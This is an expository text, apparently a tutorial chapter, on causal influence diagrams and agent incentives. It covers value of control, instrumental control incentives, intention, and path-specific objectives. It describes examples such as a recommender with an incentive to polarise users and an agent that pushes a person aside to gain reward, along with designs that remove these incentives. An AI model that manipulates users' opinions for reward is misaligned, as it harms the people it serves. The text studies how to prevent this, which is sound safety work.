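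Shachter and Heckerman distinguish the value of control from the *value of do*, which is the most the agent should pay to fix a variable at its best single value rather than leave it alone. Under control, the agent could choose a rule that always gives the variable that value, so the value of do can't exceed the value of control. In their example, a company chooses its inventory after seeing a forecast of demand. Fixing the forecast at "highest demand" doesn't raise profits, because the company then learns nothing from it about real demand. Improving the forecast does raise profits, and if there are as many possible forecasts as levels of demand, the best forecast is as good as knowing the demand in advance.

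The paper puts the value of do for the forecast at zero, which is right if the company can decline the intervention. If it can't, the value may be negative. For example, someone who relies on the barometer loses $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$ when its reading gets stuck.

Setting a variable can still improve the agent's information. In the barometer example with a battery, but with the original payoffs, a person who sees only the reading earns 0.8. Keeping the battery charged makes the reading always right and raises this to 1. The value of do for the battery is therefore 0.2, even though the battery affects the payoff only through the decision.

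The battery's value of control is also 0.2, because the battery has no parents for a more complicated rule to depend on. Shachter and Heckerman prove that the two values are also equal when $X$ d-separates its parents from the payoffs. If exposure to a disease affects health only through infection, for instance, the best infection status is the same whether or not the person was exposed. The barometer doesn't meet this condition, because the weather affects the payoff directly.

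Both values rest on the assumption that an intervention on $X$ affects other variables only through $X$. Shachter and Heckerman recall the story of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes for wealth and gets it through the death of his son. The value of controlling wealth doesn't account for this side effect. A more ordinary example is a software upgrade that fixes old bugs but introduces new ones.

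Setting a variable also differs from learning that it has a good value. In another of the paper's examples, income affects both a person's tax and what they have left to spend. The person would benefit from being able to choose to pay no tax, but learning that they will pay no tax may mean that they have lost their job.

### Why the arrows have to be causal

Value of information depends only on probabilities, so it doesn't matter whether the arrows between the agent's observations and the rest of the world point from cause to effect. The response incentive and the value of control do depend on whether the arrows are causal. Everitt and colleagues show this difference with pairs of diagrams that give the same probabilities under every policy but have different arrows.

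In one of their pairs, the arrow between two variables upstream of the decision points the other way. We can do the same in the umbrella graph by replacing $W \to B$ with $B \to W$. Let the barometer read "wet" or "dry" with equal probability, and let the weather agree with the reading with probability 0.8. Every combination of weather and reading has the same probability as before, so nobody could tell the two models apart by watching the weather and the barometer. The answers to questions about changes are different:

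| | $W \to B$ (causal) | $B \to W$ (reversed) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of observing the barometer | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Value of looking outside as well | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Best expected utility with the reading stuck | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Value of control for the barometer | 0.2 | 0 |
| Response incentive on the weather | Yes | No |

In the reversed model, sticking the needle at "dry" makes the weather dry 80% of the time, so the person can safely leave the umbrella at home. The barometer also has no parents, so there is no way to repair it.

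In Everitt and colleagues' other pair, $X$ affects the payoff, but one diagram leaves out the arrow $X \to U$. Suppose running a machine costs 1 and produces a benefit of 1. Let $D$ be 1 if the agent runs the machine, let the benefit be $X = D$, and let the payoff be $U = X - D$. The payoff is always 0, so a diagram with only the arrows $D \to X$ and $D \to U$ also fits, with $U$ constant. But an agent that could get the benefit without running the machine would earn 1, so $X$ has a value of control of 1, which the diagram without $X \to U$ does not show.

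Heckerman and Shachter used a weaker definition of a causal influence diagram, which requires only, roughly, that any variable a decision affects be one of its descendants. Both umbrella diagrams meet this condition, because carrying an umbrella affects neither the weather nor the barometer. To value an intervention, Shachter and Heckerman add it to the diagram as a decision and apply the condition again. If the diagram includes a decision that sets the weather, the barometer responds to that decision and must be its descendant. This requires a directed path from the weather to the barometer, so the diagram with the reversed arrow fails the condition.

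## Variables the agent can influence for gain

Value of control also covers variables the agent can't influence, such as the weather for the person in the windowless room, so it doesn't predict what an agent will try to affect. Everitt and colleagues therefore define a narrower property, the *instrumental control incentive*, which concerns only the influence an agent has through its decision. Whether an agent has this incentive depends on what would happen to its utility if one variable behaved as though the agent had decided differently.

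### Nested counterfactuals

In their 2020 paper, Carey and colleagues use the example of a lecturer who can put a lecture online. The decision $D$ affects attendance $A$, and both affect the students' test performance $U$, so the arrows are $D \to A$, $D \to U$ and $A \to U$. Suppose that 90% of students attend if the lecture is not online ($D = 0$) and 60% if it is ($D = 1$), and that the average test score is

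$$U = 50 + 20A + 10D,$$

with attendance written as a fraction. The lecturer wants the highest average score. This is 68 without the online lecture and 72 with it, so going online is best.

How much of this difference comes through attendance? To find out, we need the score that students would get if the lecture were online but they attended as if it were not. Setting $D$ to 0 or 1 can't show this, because either setting changes both routes to the score at once. Instead, we use two steps:

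1. Set $D = 0$ and record the attendance, which is 0.9.
2. Go back to the actual decision, $D = 1$, set attendance to the recorded 0.9, and recompute everything downstream of attendance.

The result is $50 + 18 + 10 = 78$. This is a *nested counterfactual*, because the value set in the second step is itself the result of a hypothetical change. With $\varepsilon$ again standing for all the random terms, the general definition is

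$$U_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = U_x(\varepsilon), \quad \text{where } x = X_d(\varepsilon).$$

The random terms are the same in both steps, so a student who has the flu in one has it in the other. The four combinations of decision and attendance give these scores:

| | Attendance as if not online (90%) | Attendance as if online (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lecture not online | 68 | 62 |
| Lecture online | 78 | 72 |

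Going online therefore adds 10 points directly and loses 6 through attendance, for a net gain of 4.

### The definition and its criterion

Let $U$ now stand for the agent's total utility. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi$, there are a context $o$ that can occur and an alternative decision $d$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}_\pi[U \mid o].$$

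Carey and colleagues state the conditions this way and call the incentive a "control incentive". The 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues defines the incentive for one context at a time and leaves the choice of $d$ implicit.

In the lecture example, the only optimal policy is to go online. Under that policy, the nested counterfactual for attendance changes the score from 72 to 78, so there is an instrumental control incentive on attendance. There is no such incentive on the number of students who are ill. Illness lowers attendance, but the lecturer's decision doesn't affect how many students are ill, so the nested counterfactual for illness leaves the score at 72.

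A graph admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ exactly when it has a directed path

$$D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U,$$

where $U$ is some utility node. In other words, a control path must pass through $X$.

**Soundness.** If there is no such path, then either $X$ does not descend from $D$ or no utility node descends from $X$. In the first case, $X_d(\varepsilon) = X(\varepsilon)$ for every $d$, so the second step sets $X$ to the value it already had. In the second case, changing $X$ does not affect any payoff. Either way, $U_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = U(\varepsilon)$ for all values of the random terms and under every policy, so there is no incentive in any model on the graph.

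**Completeness.** If there is such a path, let $D$ be 0 or 1, let each later node on the path copy its predecessor, and set every other node to 0. The agent's utility then equals $D$, so the only optimal policy is $D = 1$, which gives utility 1. If $X$ took the value it would have under $D = 0$, the nodes after it would copy that 0 and the agent would get 0 instead of 1, so there is an incentive on $X$.

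The proof doesn't need an info path, because the agent in the copying model has a reason to influence $X$ even though everything it observes is constant. The criteria for response incentives and value of control use the minimal reduction because a variable can matter by informing the agent. Here $X$ comes after the decision, so it can't inform that decision.

If a graph admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$, it also admits value of control for $X$, because the path from $X$ to the payoff contains no information links and so remains in the minimal reduction. The converse is false, since the graph admits value of control for the weather but no instrumental control incentive on it. In a particular model, the incentive can exist without value of control, because the incentive can concern control the agent already has, while value of control measures only the gain from more control.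 In the copying model, for example, the agent already sets $X$ to 1 through its decision and earns the maximum, so it would gain nothing from a separate way of setting $X$.

### Recommending posts

The main example of Everitt and colleagues is an algorithm that recommends posts to a user and tries to get as many clicks as possible. It has a model of the user's original opinions. The posts affect clicks directly, because some are more appealing than others, but they can also change the user's opinions, which affect clicks in turn:

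$$\text{posts} \to \text{clicks}, \qquad \text{posts} \to \text{influenced opinions} \to \text{clicks}.$$

The designers want posts that match the user's interests, not an algorithm that polarises users to make their clicks easier to predict. But influenced opinions lie on a control path, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on them. Clicks are the only other variable with such an incentive. The original opinions and the algorithm's model of them admit value of control, but the posts can't affect either.

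For example, suppose the algorithm shows ten posts, which are either all measured or all polarising. The user starts with moderate opinions, which measured posts leave unchanged and polarising posts make extreme. The number of clicks is as follows:

| | Moderate opinions | Extreme opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Measured posts | 5 | 6 |
| Polarising posts | 4 | 8 |

Measured posts get 5 clicks, while polarising posts make the user's opinions extreme and get 8. If the user saw the polarising posts but kept the opinions they would have had after measured ones, the posts would get only 4 clicks. Polarising posts therefore get more clicks than measured ones only because they change the user's opinions.

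Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the algorithm for *predicted* clicks, using a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The posts would still influence the user's opinions, but those opinions would no longer have an arrow to the payoff. In the example, the predicted clicks would be 5 for measured posts and 4 for polarising ones, so the algorithm would choose the measured posts. It would still have an incentive to influence predicted clicks, and therefore to show posts that the user likes.

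For this to work, the click predictions must not include the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions. Suppose the model learned from users who each saw ten polarising posts in a row. By the later posts, these users had extreme opinions and clicked 8 times on average. The model would then predict 8 clicks for polarising posts, and the algorithm would choose them again. There would still be no control path through the current user's opinions, so the criterion would correctly rule out an instrumental control incentive on them. But the user would see the same posts as before the redesign. Carey and colleagues warn generally that the lack of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as its proxy. They suggest training the model on users who each saw only one post, or using a model that treats posts as independent.

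*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) instead defines the reward as the clicks the user would have given after seeing inert posts that leave opinions unchanged. This states more exactly what the prediction should be, but nobody can observe these clicks, because the real user has seen the real posts. Inferring them requires longer records of behaviour and further assumptions about how opinions change.

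### Side effects, losses and backups

Every optimal policy may affect a variable that the agent has no incentive to influence. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the insurance pays 10 and the garage was worth 4, so the fire earns Bob 6 and doing nothing earns him 0. Every optimal policy destroys the car, but Bob would still have earned 6 if the car had survived, so he has no incentive to influence what happens to it. He does have an incentive to influence the insurance payment, because without it the fire would have cost him 4.

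Protecting the car therefore requires another concept, which Carey calls an *impact incentive*. It is present on $X$ if, under every optimal policy, $X$ differs from its value under some baseline policy by more than a chosen amount on average. A graph admits an impact incentive on $X$ exactly when $X$ and some utility node both descend from the decision, whether or not $X$ leads to the payoff. The car meets this condition. Penalising the agent for changing $X$ can limit such side effects, but the penalty adds an arrow from $X$ to the agent's payoff. This creates an instrumental control incentive on $X$, because the agent now has a reason to keep $X$ near its baseline value.

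The definition also doesn't require that the agent gain from its effect on $X$. Carey describes the incentive as present where an agent can increase its expected utility by influencing a variable, but the formula only requires the two expected utilities to differ. Going online lowers attendance, and the lecturer loses 6 points as a result. The lecturer would prefer to go online without lowering attendance, but no available decision allows that. Attendance still meets the definition because the effect changes the lecturer's expected utility, so the incentive doesn't show that the lecturer wants the effect.

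When a variable helps through one route and harms through another, the definition counts only the net effect. Suppose a shop manager can turn up the music. Louder music makes some customers spend more, which adds 2 to the day's profit, but drives others away, which subtracts 2. Setting the volume to the level it would have under the other decision leaves total profit the same, so there is no incentive on volume. There is an incentive on both the amount gained and the amount lost, because changing either one alone would change the total. The incentive on volume is absent only because the two effects cancel exactly. Carey notes that it is still unknown how often an incentive that a graph admits is present, and suggests that an argument like Meek's might settle this.

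The incentive can also be absent when an agent has two ways to reach the same goal. Suppose someone presses a button that sends a message by both email and letter, and gets a utility of 1 if at least one arrives. If both always arrive, losing either one makes no difference because the other still gets there. So there is no incentive on either one, even though each lies on a control path and the sender pressed the button to get the message through. Carey solves this problem by extending the definition to sets of variables, since losing both the email and the letter would reduce the sender's utility from 1 to 0.

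### Incentive and intention

These cases suggest that having an incentive on a variable differs from intending to affect it. In 2015, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues gave an account of intention that also uses influence diagrams. According to Everitt and colleagues, the account works by hypothetically deleting nodes to find which ones the agent intends to control, and it picks out only those that determine the optimal policy. Everitt's group considers this more refined than their own incentive concept, but objects that the definition isn't properly formal and may not apply to every diagram.

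Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner proposed another account in 2018, which Ward and colleagues build on. Both compare the agent's policy with an alternative, and ask whether the alternative would have been just as good if it were guaranteed to have some of the same effects. Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy and $\hat\pi$ a worse alternative. Leaving aside differences between random settings, the agent intends its effect on $X$ if $X$ belongs to a set of variables $Y$ such that

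$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U_{Y_\pi}] \geq \mathbb{E}_\pi[U]$$

and no smaller part of $Y$ is enough. On the right is what the agent actually expects to earn. On the left is what the alternative would earn if the variables in $Y$ took the values they have under $\pi$. If Bob were guaranteed the insurance money without a fire, he would earn 10 instead of 6, so he intends to get the money. Guaranteeing that Alice's car is destroyed would not make it any more attractive to leave the garage standing.

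The set $Y$ is needed because an agent can have several reasons, none of which is enough on its own. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 2 and the donation costs 3, for a net gain of 3. If she could keep the money and still get one benefit, she would gain only 2 and so would still donate, but any two benefits would give her 4, and she would keep the money. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so she intends all three. Giving also signs her up for a newsletter, but she doesn't intend that because no smallest set that would change her decision includes it.

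The two definitions give these verdicts:

| Variable | On a control path | Instrumental control incentive | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's insurance money | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alice's car | No | No | No |
| Attendance at the lecture | Yes | Yes | No |
| Arrival of the email, with the letter as a backup | Yes | No | Yes |

If attendance at an offline lecture were guaranteed to fall to 60%, the average score would be 62, which is even worse than before, so low attendance is not part of the reason for going online. The email is intended because, if it were guaranteed to arrive, pressing the button would be unnecessary.

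Carey calls this test *additive* intent because it gives the alternative policy an effect it lacked. He also defines *subtractive* intent, which holds if the agent's own policy would do as badly as the alternative without its effect on the variables. In the example of the email and the letter, guaranteeing either one is enough for additive intent, but subtractive intent requires removing the agent's effect on both. Subtractive intent is closer to the incentive because both start from the optimal policy, but it requires utility to fall to the alternative's level, while the incentive requires only that utility change.

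All three have the same graphical criterion, a control path through the variable. The graph can therefore show that an agent has neither an incentive nor an intention to influence the variable, but it can't distinguish between the two when a path exists.

An incentive concerns a variable, but people usually want to know which *outcome* an agent intended. For example, suppose a robotic surgeon operates on a patient who would certainly die without surgery, and the patient dies anyway. The surgeon intended to influence whether the patient survived, but it didn't intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner propose that an agent intends an outcome if it intends to influence the variable and the outcome is the best one possible under its policy. Ward and colleagues object, using the example of a recommender that earns its highest reward when the user happens to fall asleep with the app running.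 Under that rule, the recommender intends the user to watch when the user falls asleep, which it cannot influence, but not when its recommendations keep the user watching.

Ward and colleagues therefore also specify the random settings in which the policy's effects are guaranteed, and keep this set as small as possible. They exclude the setting where the user is asleep, because the user would have left the app running under any policy. They prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. Intention therefore depends on the agent's model, while the incentive usually concerns the real environment. In one of their examples, Louis sets out to kill his uncle, loses control of his car on the way, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. In Louis's model, the uncle and the pedestrian are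 different people, so he didn't intend to kill the pedestrian.

An AI system's beliefs are hard to examine, so Ward and colleagues propose a second test based on behaviour. They guarantee an outcome and check whether the system changes its policy. When a user asked the language model GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, it told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user an ambulance.

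The behavioural test agrees with the original definition if the system is optimal after every change to its environment and switches policy only for a strict gain. Without these assumptions, the test can give the wrong result. For example, GPT-4 translated a French text with instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence both guaranteed the outcome and drew attention to the text's subject.

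### Objectives that leave out a path

Designers can use the nested counterfactual as an objective. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, consider variables for which it is hard to write down a good reward and which are easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. They call these variables *delicate*. Instead of maximising its ordinary utility, the agent chooses the action $a$ that maximises

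$$\mathbb{E}[U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}],$$

where the delicate variables $Z$ take the values they would have under a default action $\bar a$. (Where there are later decisions, the designer assumes a policy for them.) The agent therefore gets no credit for effects that pass through $Z$. The modified problem has no control path through $Z$, so it admits neither an instrumental control incentive nor an intention to influence $Z$.

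In the simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. Under the path-specific objective, the agent evaluates each action as if the person were still blocking the short way, so the short way earns nothing and the agent goes the long way. But if the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short way, so it responds to the person's position even though it has no reason to change it.

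Rewarding predicted clicks also uses the same method, with opinions fixed at their starting point. Designers can instead simulate how the delicate variables would change under a trusted policy, or use a simple rule for how they normally change. In each case, the values must not depend on the agent's action, or the control path would return.

This method removes the agent's reason to influence a delicate variable, but the agent may still influence it. Farquhar and colleagues show this in a simulation of content recommendation where users become more interested in the topics they see. All three ways of setting the default reduced the change in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but preferences still drifted, as they did somewhat even when recommendations were random. The method is safe only if the variable is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm,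 and Farquhar and colleagues say that stability seems hard to prove. They relate this to Armstrong and Gorman's 2021 argument that an agent may systematically influence a variable it has no incentive to influence, if that variable carries information about the agent's utility. For instance, the posts that most interest a user today may also radicalise them.

Carey suggests choosing between this method and a penalty for moving away from a baseline according to what the designer wants to prevent. If it is acceptable for users to develop new interests as long as the algorithm doesn't manipulate them, a path-specific objective is suitable. If the algorithm should also protect users from extreme content that others produce, the penalty is better.

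Experiments also often can't determine the path-specific objective. Suppose a post changes how much time a user spends on the site, and this affects clicks both directly and through the user's opinions. The objective requires time on the site to have its new value on the direct route and its default value on the route through opinions. No real user can be in both situations at once. A simulator can run both situations with the same random terms, but without one, designers need extra assumptions or an approximation.

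Whether a graph admits an incentive to influence a variable can also depend on which part of a system the analyst treats as the agent. Carey's example is a program that uses *Q-learning*, meaning it learns to estimate the future reward $q(s,d)$ of taking action $d$ in state $s$, then takes the action with the highest estimate. If the whole program is the agent and its payoff is the actual reward, the next state of the world lies on a control path, so the graph admits an incentive to influence it. If only the part that picks the highest estimate is the agent, with that estimate as its payoff, the next state has no path to the payoff and counts as a side effect. The program is physically the same in both cases, and its effect on the next state can be just as finely tuned to earning reward.

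## Several decisions, and why one pair of paths is not enough

With a single decision, an observation has value in some model whenever an info path and a control path end at the same payoff. If the agent makes several decisions, however, the control path may run through a later one, where the agent can make up for the missing observation. An analyst then needs another pair of paths for the later decision, and sometimes many more pairs, to show that the observation can still have value.

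### Solving decisions one at a time

The diagrams that van Merwijk and colleagues study do not assume that the agent remembers its earlier observations and choices. The agent knows one of these at a later decision only if the graph has an information link from it to that decision.

Forgetting can make decisions hard to optimize separately. Suppose someone hides a spare key in the shed or under a flowerpot, and a year later has forgotten where it is. The best place to look depends on the rule they followed when hiding it. A graph is *soluble* if the agent can choose an optimal rule for each decision without knowing which rules it followed at earlier ones.

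To test for solubility, we give each decision $D_i$ an extra parent $\Pi_i$, called a *policy node*, which stands for the rule the agent follows there. The graph is soluble if we can put the decisions in an order $D_1, \dots, D_n$ such that

$$\Pi_j \perp \mathbf{U}_{D_i} \;\mid\; \{D_i\} \cup \mathrm{Pa}(D_i) \qquad \text{whenever } j < i.$$

Once we know the agent's choice at $D_i$ and everything it observes there, the earlier rules give no further information about the payoffs that $D_i$ affects.

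The graph for the spare key is $D_1 \to U \leftarrow D_2$. It fails the test because the path $\Pi_1 \to D_1 \to U$ is active given $D_2$, and reversing the order of the decisions doesn't help. If the person remembers the hiding place, the graph also has the link $D_1 \to D_2$, so $D_1$ is in the conditioning set and blocks the path.

An agent with perfect memory knows, at each decision, all its earlier choices and everything it observed when making them. Its graph is always soluble. Any path from $\Pi_j$ goes through $D_j$. If the path leaves $D_j$ along an outgoing arrow, $D_j$ blocks it. If it goes backwards along an information link, it reaches an observation the agent still remembers, which blocks it.

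Solubility is less demanding than perfect memory because, as Carey explains, it lets the agent forget information that is no longer useful for choosing an optimal policy. For example, someone solving a Rubik's cube can forget their earlier moves and the cube's earlier positions, because the current position blocks every path from the earlier rules to the result.

In a soluble graph, we can find an optimal policy by *backward induction*. We start with the last decision and find the best option in each context. The rules for earlier decisions don't affect which option is best, so we can assume any rules that make all the contexts possible. We then treat the last decision as a chance node that follows the rule we found, and move on to the decision before it.

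### When one removal leads to another

The test for a nonrequisite link is the same as before, applied to one decision at a time. But with several decisions, removing one link can make another nonrequisite.

Suppose the person in the windowless room reads the barometer $B$ and writes "wet" or "dry" on a note, which is the decision $N$. At the front door, they have forgotten the reading, but they can see the note and the weather $W$. They then decide whether to take the umbrella, $D$. The arrows are

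$$W \to B \to N \to D \to U, \qquad W \to D, \qquad W \to U.$$

The removal goes as follows:

1. The link $B \to N$ is requisite at first. The note has a control path $N \to D \to U$, and the barometer has an info path $B \leftarrow W \to U$, which is active because the person hasn't seen the weather when writing the note.
2. The link $N \to D$ is nonrequisite. The decision $D$ blocks the path $N \to D \to U$, and the observed weather blocks all the others. We remove this link.
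3. The note no longer has a control path, so $B \to N$ is now nonrequisite too. We remove it as well.

Only the link from the weather to the umbrella decision remains, and the number of deterministic policies falls from 64 to 8. The barometer was requisite at first only because the note might have influenced the umbrella decision.

None of these removals lowers the agent's best expected utility. If we fix an optimal policy and treat every decision except $D_i$ as a chance node that follows its rule in that policy, we get a problem whose only decision is $D_i$. A nonrequisite observation has zero value in that problem, so the agent can ignore it at $D_i$ and still do as well as before. The same argument applies to each later removal.

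Nilsson and Lauritzen proposed this repeated test in 2000. Van Merwijk and colleagues credit them with proving that it is sound, meaning that if the minimal reduction lacks the link $X \to D$, then $X$ has zero value of information for $D$ in every model on the graph.

### A later decision that supplies the answer

To show that the test is also complete, we need a model for each remaining link in which that link has value. The matching game gives the link value when there is a single decision, but it can fail to do so when there are more.

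Van Merwijk and colleagues give an example with a decision $D$ and a later decision $D'$. Carey and colleagues analyse the same example and list what the agent observes at each point. The arrows, with the letters changed to fit those used here, are

$$X \to D \to V \to D' \to U, \qquad V \to R \leftarrow Q \to U,$$

together with $X \to D'$, $R \to D'$ and $X \to U$. The agent therefore observes $X$ at $D$, and $X$, $V$ and $R$ at $D'$. It never observes $Q$. All four information links are requisite, so the graph is its own minimal reduction.

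Suppose we want the link $X \to D$ to have value. Its control path is $D \to V \to D' \to U$ and its info path is $X \to U$. In the matching game, $X$ is a fair bit, $V$ copies the choice at $D$, and the payoff is 1 if the choice at $D'$ equals $X$. The agent can get a payoff of 1 by copying $X$ at $D$ and then copying $V$ at $D'$. But it also sees $X$ at $D'$, so it can ignore $V$ and choose $D' = X$. This gives a payoff of 1 whatever the agent did at $D$, so observing $X$ at $D$ has no value.

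Dropping the link $X \to D'$ would prevent this, but the graph would no longer be soluble. $V$ would then be a message about $X$ that the agent could interpret only if it knew its rule at $D$. In the policy-node test, observing $V$ would open the collider in $\Pi_D \to D \leftarrow X \to U$, and nothing else would block this path.

### The game with two envelopes

The modeller has to give the agent a reason to act on $V$ at $D'$. There is no arrow from $V$ to $U$, so the payoff can't depend directly on whether the choice at $D'$ matches $V$. But the link $V \to D'$ has its own info path, $V \to R \leftarrow Q \to U$, and van Merwijk and colleagues build a second game on it.

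Two sealed envelopes, numbered 0 and 1, each contain a random bit. At $D$, the agent picks one to open. At $D'$, it knows the value of $X$, which envelope it opened, and the bit inside. It then names an envelope and says which bit that envelope contains. The agent earns 1 if it gets the bit right, and another 1 if the number of the envelope it named equals $X$.

| Node | Value |
|---|---|
| $X$ | A fair bit |
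| $V$ | A copy of the choice at $D$, which is the number of the opened envelope |
| $Q$ | Two independent fair bits, $Q[0]$ and $Q[1]$ |
| $R$ | $Q[V]$, the bit in the opened envelope |
| $D'$ | A pair $(i, j)$, claiming that envelope $i$ contains bit $j$ |
| $U$ | 1 if $i = X$, plus 1 if $Q[i] = j$ |

There are four deterministic rules for $D$. At $D'$, the agent has four options in each of eight contexts, which gives $4^8 = 65{,}536$ rules and 262,144 policies in all. Since the graph is soluble, we don't need to compare all of these. We can first find the best option in each context at $D'$, which depends only on whether the agent has opened the envelope whose number is $X$:

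| | Name the opened envelope and give its bit | Name the other envelope and guess |
|---|---|---|
| Opened envelope is number $X$ | 2 | 0.5 |
| Opened envelope is not number $X$ | 1 | 1.5 |

The agent's other options are to name the opened envelope and give the wrong bit, which earns 1 less than giving the right one.

An agent that sees $X$ at $D$ can always open envelope $X$, so its best expected utility is 2. If it doesn't see $X$ until $D'$, it opens the right envelope half the time. When it opens the wrong one, it does best to name the other and guess. Its best expected utility is therefore

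$$\tfrac12 \times 2 + \tfrac12 \times 1.5 = 1.75,$$

whichever envelope it opens, and choosing an envelope at random gives the same average. Observing $X$ at $D$ is worth $2 - 1.75 = 0.25$, even though the agent sees $X$ later anyway.

The result depends on how much the agent earns for giving the right bit. If this is $c$ instead of 1, the same calculation gives

$$\mathrm{VoI}(X) = \tfrac12 \min\!\left(1, \tfrac{c}{2}\right).$$

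With $c = 0$, the agent can name envelope $X$ without penalty, as in the matching game, and the observation is worth nothing. The observation's value rises to 0.5 at $c = 2$ and stays there. Beyond that point, the agent always names the envelope it opened, even if that envelope is the wrong one.

If the graph had a third decision between $D'$ and $U$, the problem would return, because the agent could replace its answer at $D'$ with a better one. The modeller could add another game with four envelopes, one for each answer the agent can give at $D'$. The general proof organises these additional games.

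### Systems and trees

For a link $X \to D$ in the minimal reduction, van Merwijk and colleagues define a *system* as the set of paths that the single-decision proof uses: a control path from $D$, an info path from $X$ to the same utility node, and a shortest directed path to $D$ from each collider on the info path. With several decisions, a path in the system may go through an information link into another decision. Van Merwijk and colleagues then choose a system for that link too, and repeat this until every such link has one. The result is a *tree of systems*, with the system for the original link at the root.

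The tree for the envelope game has two systems. The root contains the control path $D \to V \to D' \to U$ and the info path $X \to U$. This control path uses the link $V \to D'$, which therefore gets a second system, with the control path $D' \to U$, the info path $V \to R \leftarrow Q \to U$ and the link $R \to D'$ for the collider $R$.

Another system is always available, because every link in the minimal reduction is requisite and therefore has the necessary paths. The process ends because, in a soluble graph, each new system belongs to a later decision than the one before. If the info path for $D$ instead went through an earlier decision $E$, the policy node of $E$ would have an active path to the payoff, so the best choice at $D$ could depend on the rule at $E$.

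### Copying nodes

Different systems may use the same node for different purposes. To keep these purposes separate, van Merwijk and colleagues give each system its own copy of the node, build a model on the enlarged graph, and then merge the copies. A merged chance or decision node holds the values of all its copies, and a merged utility node holds the sum of its copies' values. In the envelope game, $U$ already adds one payoff from each system.

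Merging must not change what the agent can know when it decides. The paper therefore requires the map from the enlarged graph to the original, which it calls an *ID homomorphism*, to meet four conditions:

1. Each copy has the same type as its original.
2. Each arrow in the enlarged graph either corresponds to an arrow in the original or joins two copies of the same node.
3. If the agent observes a node at some decision in the original graph, it observes every copy of that node at every copy of that decision.
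4. An information link joins any two copies of the same decision.

The enlarged graph can leave out an arrow into a chance or utility node, because the modeller can define the node so that it doesn't depend on that parent, but it must keep every information link, because the agent decides whether to use an observation. The copies of a decision need links between them so that the agent can coordinate its choices, as it could with a single decision.

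Under these conditions, every policy on the enlarged graph corresponds to exactly one policy on the original, with the same expected utility. If $X$ has positive value on the enlarged graph, it also has positive value on the original, because removing the link $X \to D$ from the original corresponds to removing the links from all copies of $X$ to all copies of $D$ in the enlarged graph. The agent loses at least as much from removing all these links as from removing only one of them.

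Two more changes put the tree into what the paper calls *normal form*. If an info path starts with a backward arrow, $X \leftarrow Y$, the first change inserts a copy $O$ of $X$, so that the path starts $X \to O \leftarrow Y$. The agent observes both $X$ and $O$, so $X$ can be the number of an envelope and $O$ can reveal its contents. The last change removes all arrows around the tree that no system uses, except information links.

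### Solving the tree from the end

Each system now gets its own game, which is a matching game if the info path runs forwards from $X$ to the utility node. Otherwise, it is an envelope game with a string of random bits at each source. The value of the first collider is the bit of the first string at the position given by $X$. The value of each later collider is the bitwise exclusive-or of the two neighbouring strings.

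For example, suppose there are two colliders and two strings, $F = 01$ and $Q = 11$, with positions numbered 0 and 1. If $X = 1$, the first collider shows $F[1] = 1$ and the second shows $F \oplus Q = 10$. The agent can work out that $Q[1] = 1 \oplus 0 = 1$. It also knows that $Q[0]$ differs from $F[0]$, but it knows nothing about $F[0]$, so $Q[0]$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent can therefore be sure of only the bit of $Q$ at position $X$.

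In this model, the agent can earn the full payoff in every system by passing on the value it observes at each decision. Every optimal policy must therefore earn the full payoff in every system. Van Merwijk and colleagues show that this is possible only if the agent passes on the values correctly, starting with the latest decisions and working backwards:

1. In a system with no further systems below it, no later decision can change the agent's answer. The agent knows only one bit of $Q$, and the authors prove that in a normal form tree it can't learn the others from outside. It can therefore be sure of the payoff only if it names the position it observed.
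2. Once the later decisions pass on their values correctly, the same reasoning applies to the system above them, and so on up to the root.
3. At the root, the agent's choice has to depend on $X$, which is a fair bit independent of its other observations. Without the link $X \to D$, the agent can't get this choice right every time, so its best expected utility is lower.

The agent needs to pass on the values only in situations that can arise under an optimal policy. In the envelope game with $c = 1$, an agent that has opened the wrong envelope does better to name the other one, but an agent that sees $X$ at $D$ never opens the wrong envelope under an optimal policy.

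The theorem for several decisions is as follows. For any soluble graph with a link $X \to D$ from a chance node $X$,

$$\text{the graph admits positive value of information of } X \text{ for } D \iff X \to D \text{ is in the minimal reduction.}$$

Van Merwijk and colleagues present this as the first complete graphical criterion for value of information with several decisions. In the earlier work they review, only Nielsen and Jensen had attempted one, and their proof was faulty. The theorem doesn't cover links through which an agent remembers its own earlier decisions, since an agent that always makes the same choice doesn't need to remember it.

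If the agent doesn't yet observe $X$ at $D$, the analyst can add the link $X \to D$ and apply the test, but only if the new graph is soluble. For example, the envelope graph is soluble when the agent observes $X$ at neither decision. Adding only $X \to D$ lets $V$ carry information about $X$, which makes the graph insoluble. The analyst then can't use the theorem to determine whether observing $X$ at $D$ could have value.

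### Influence through the agent's own later choices

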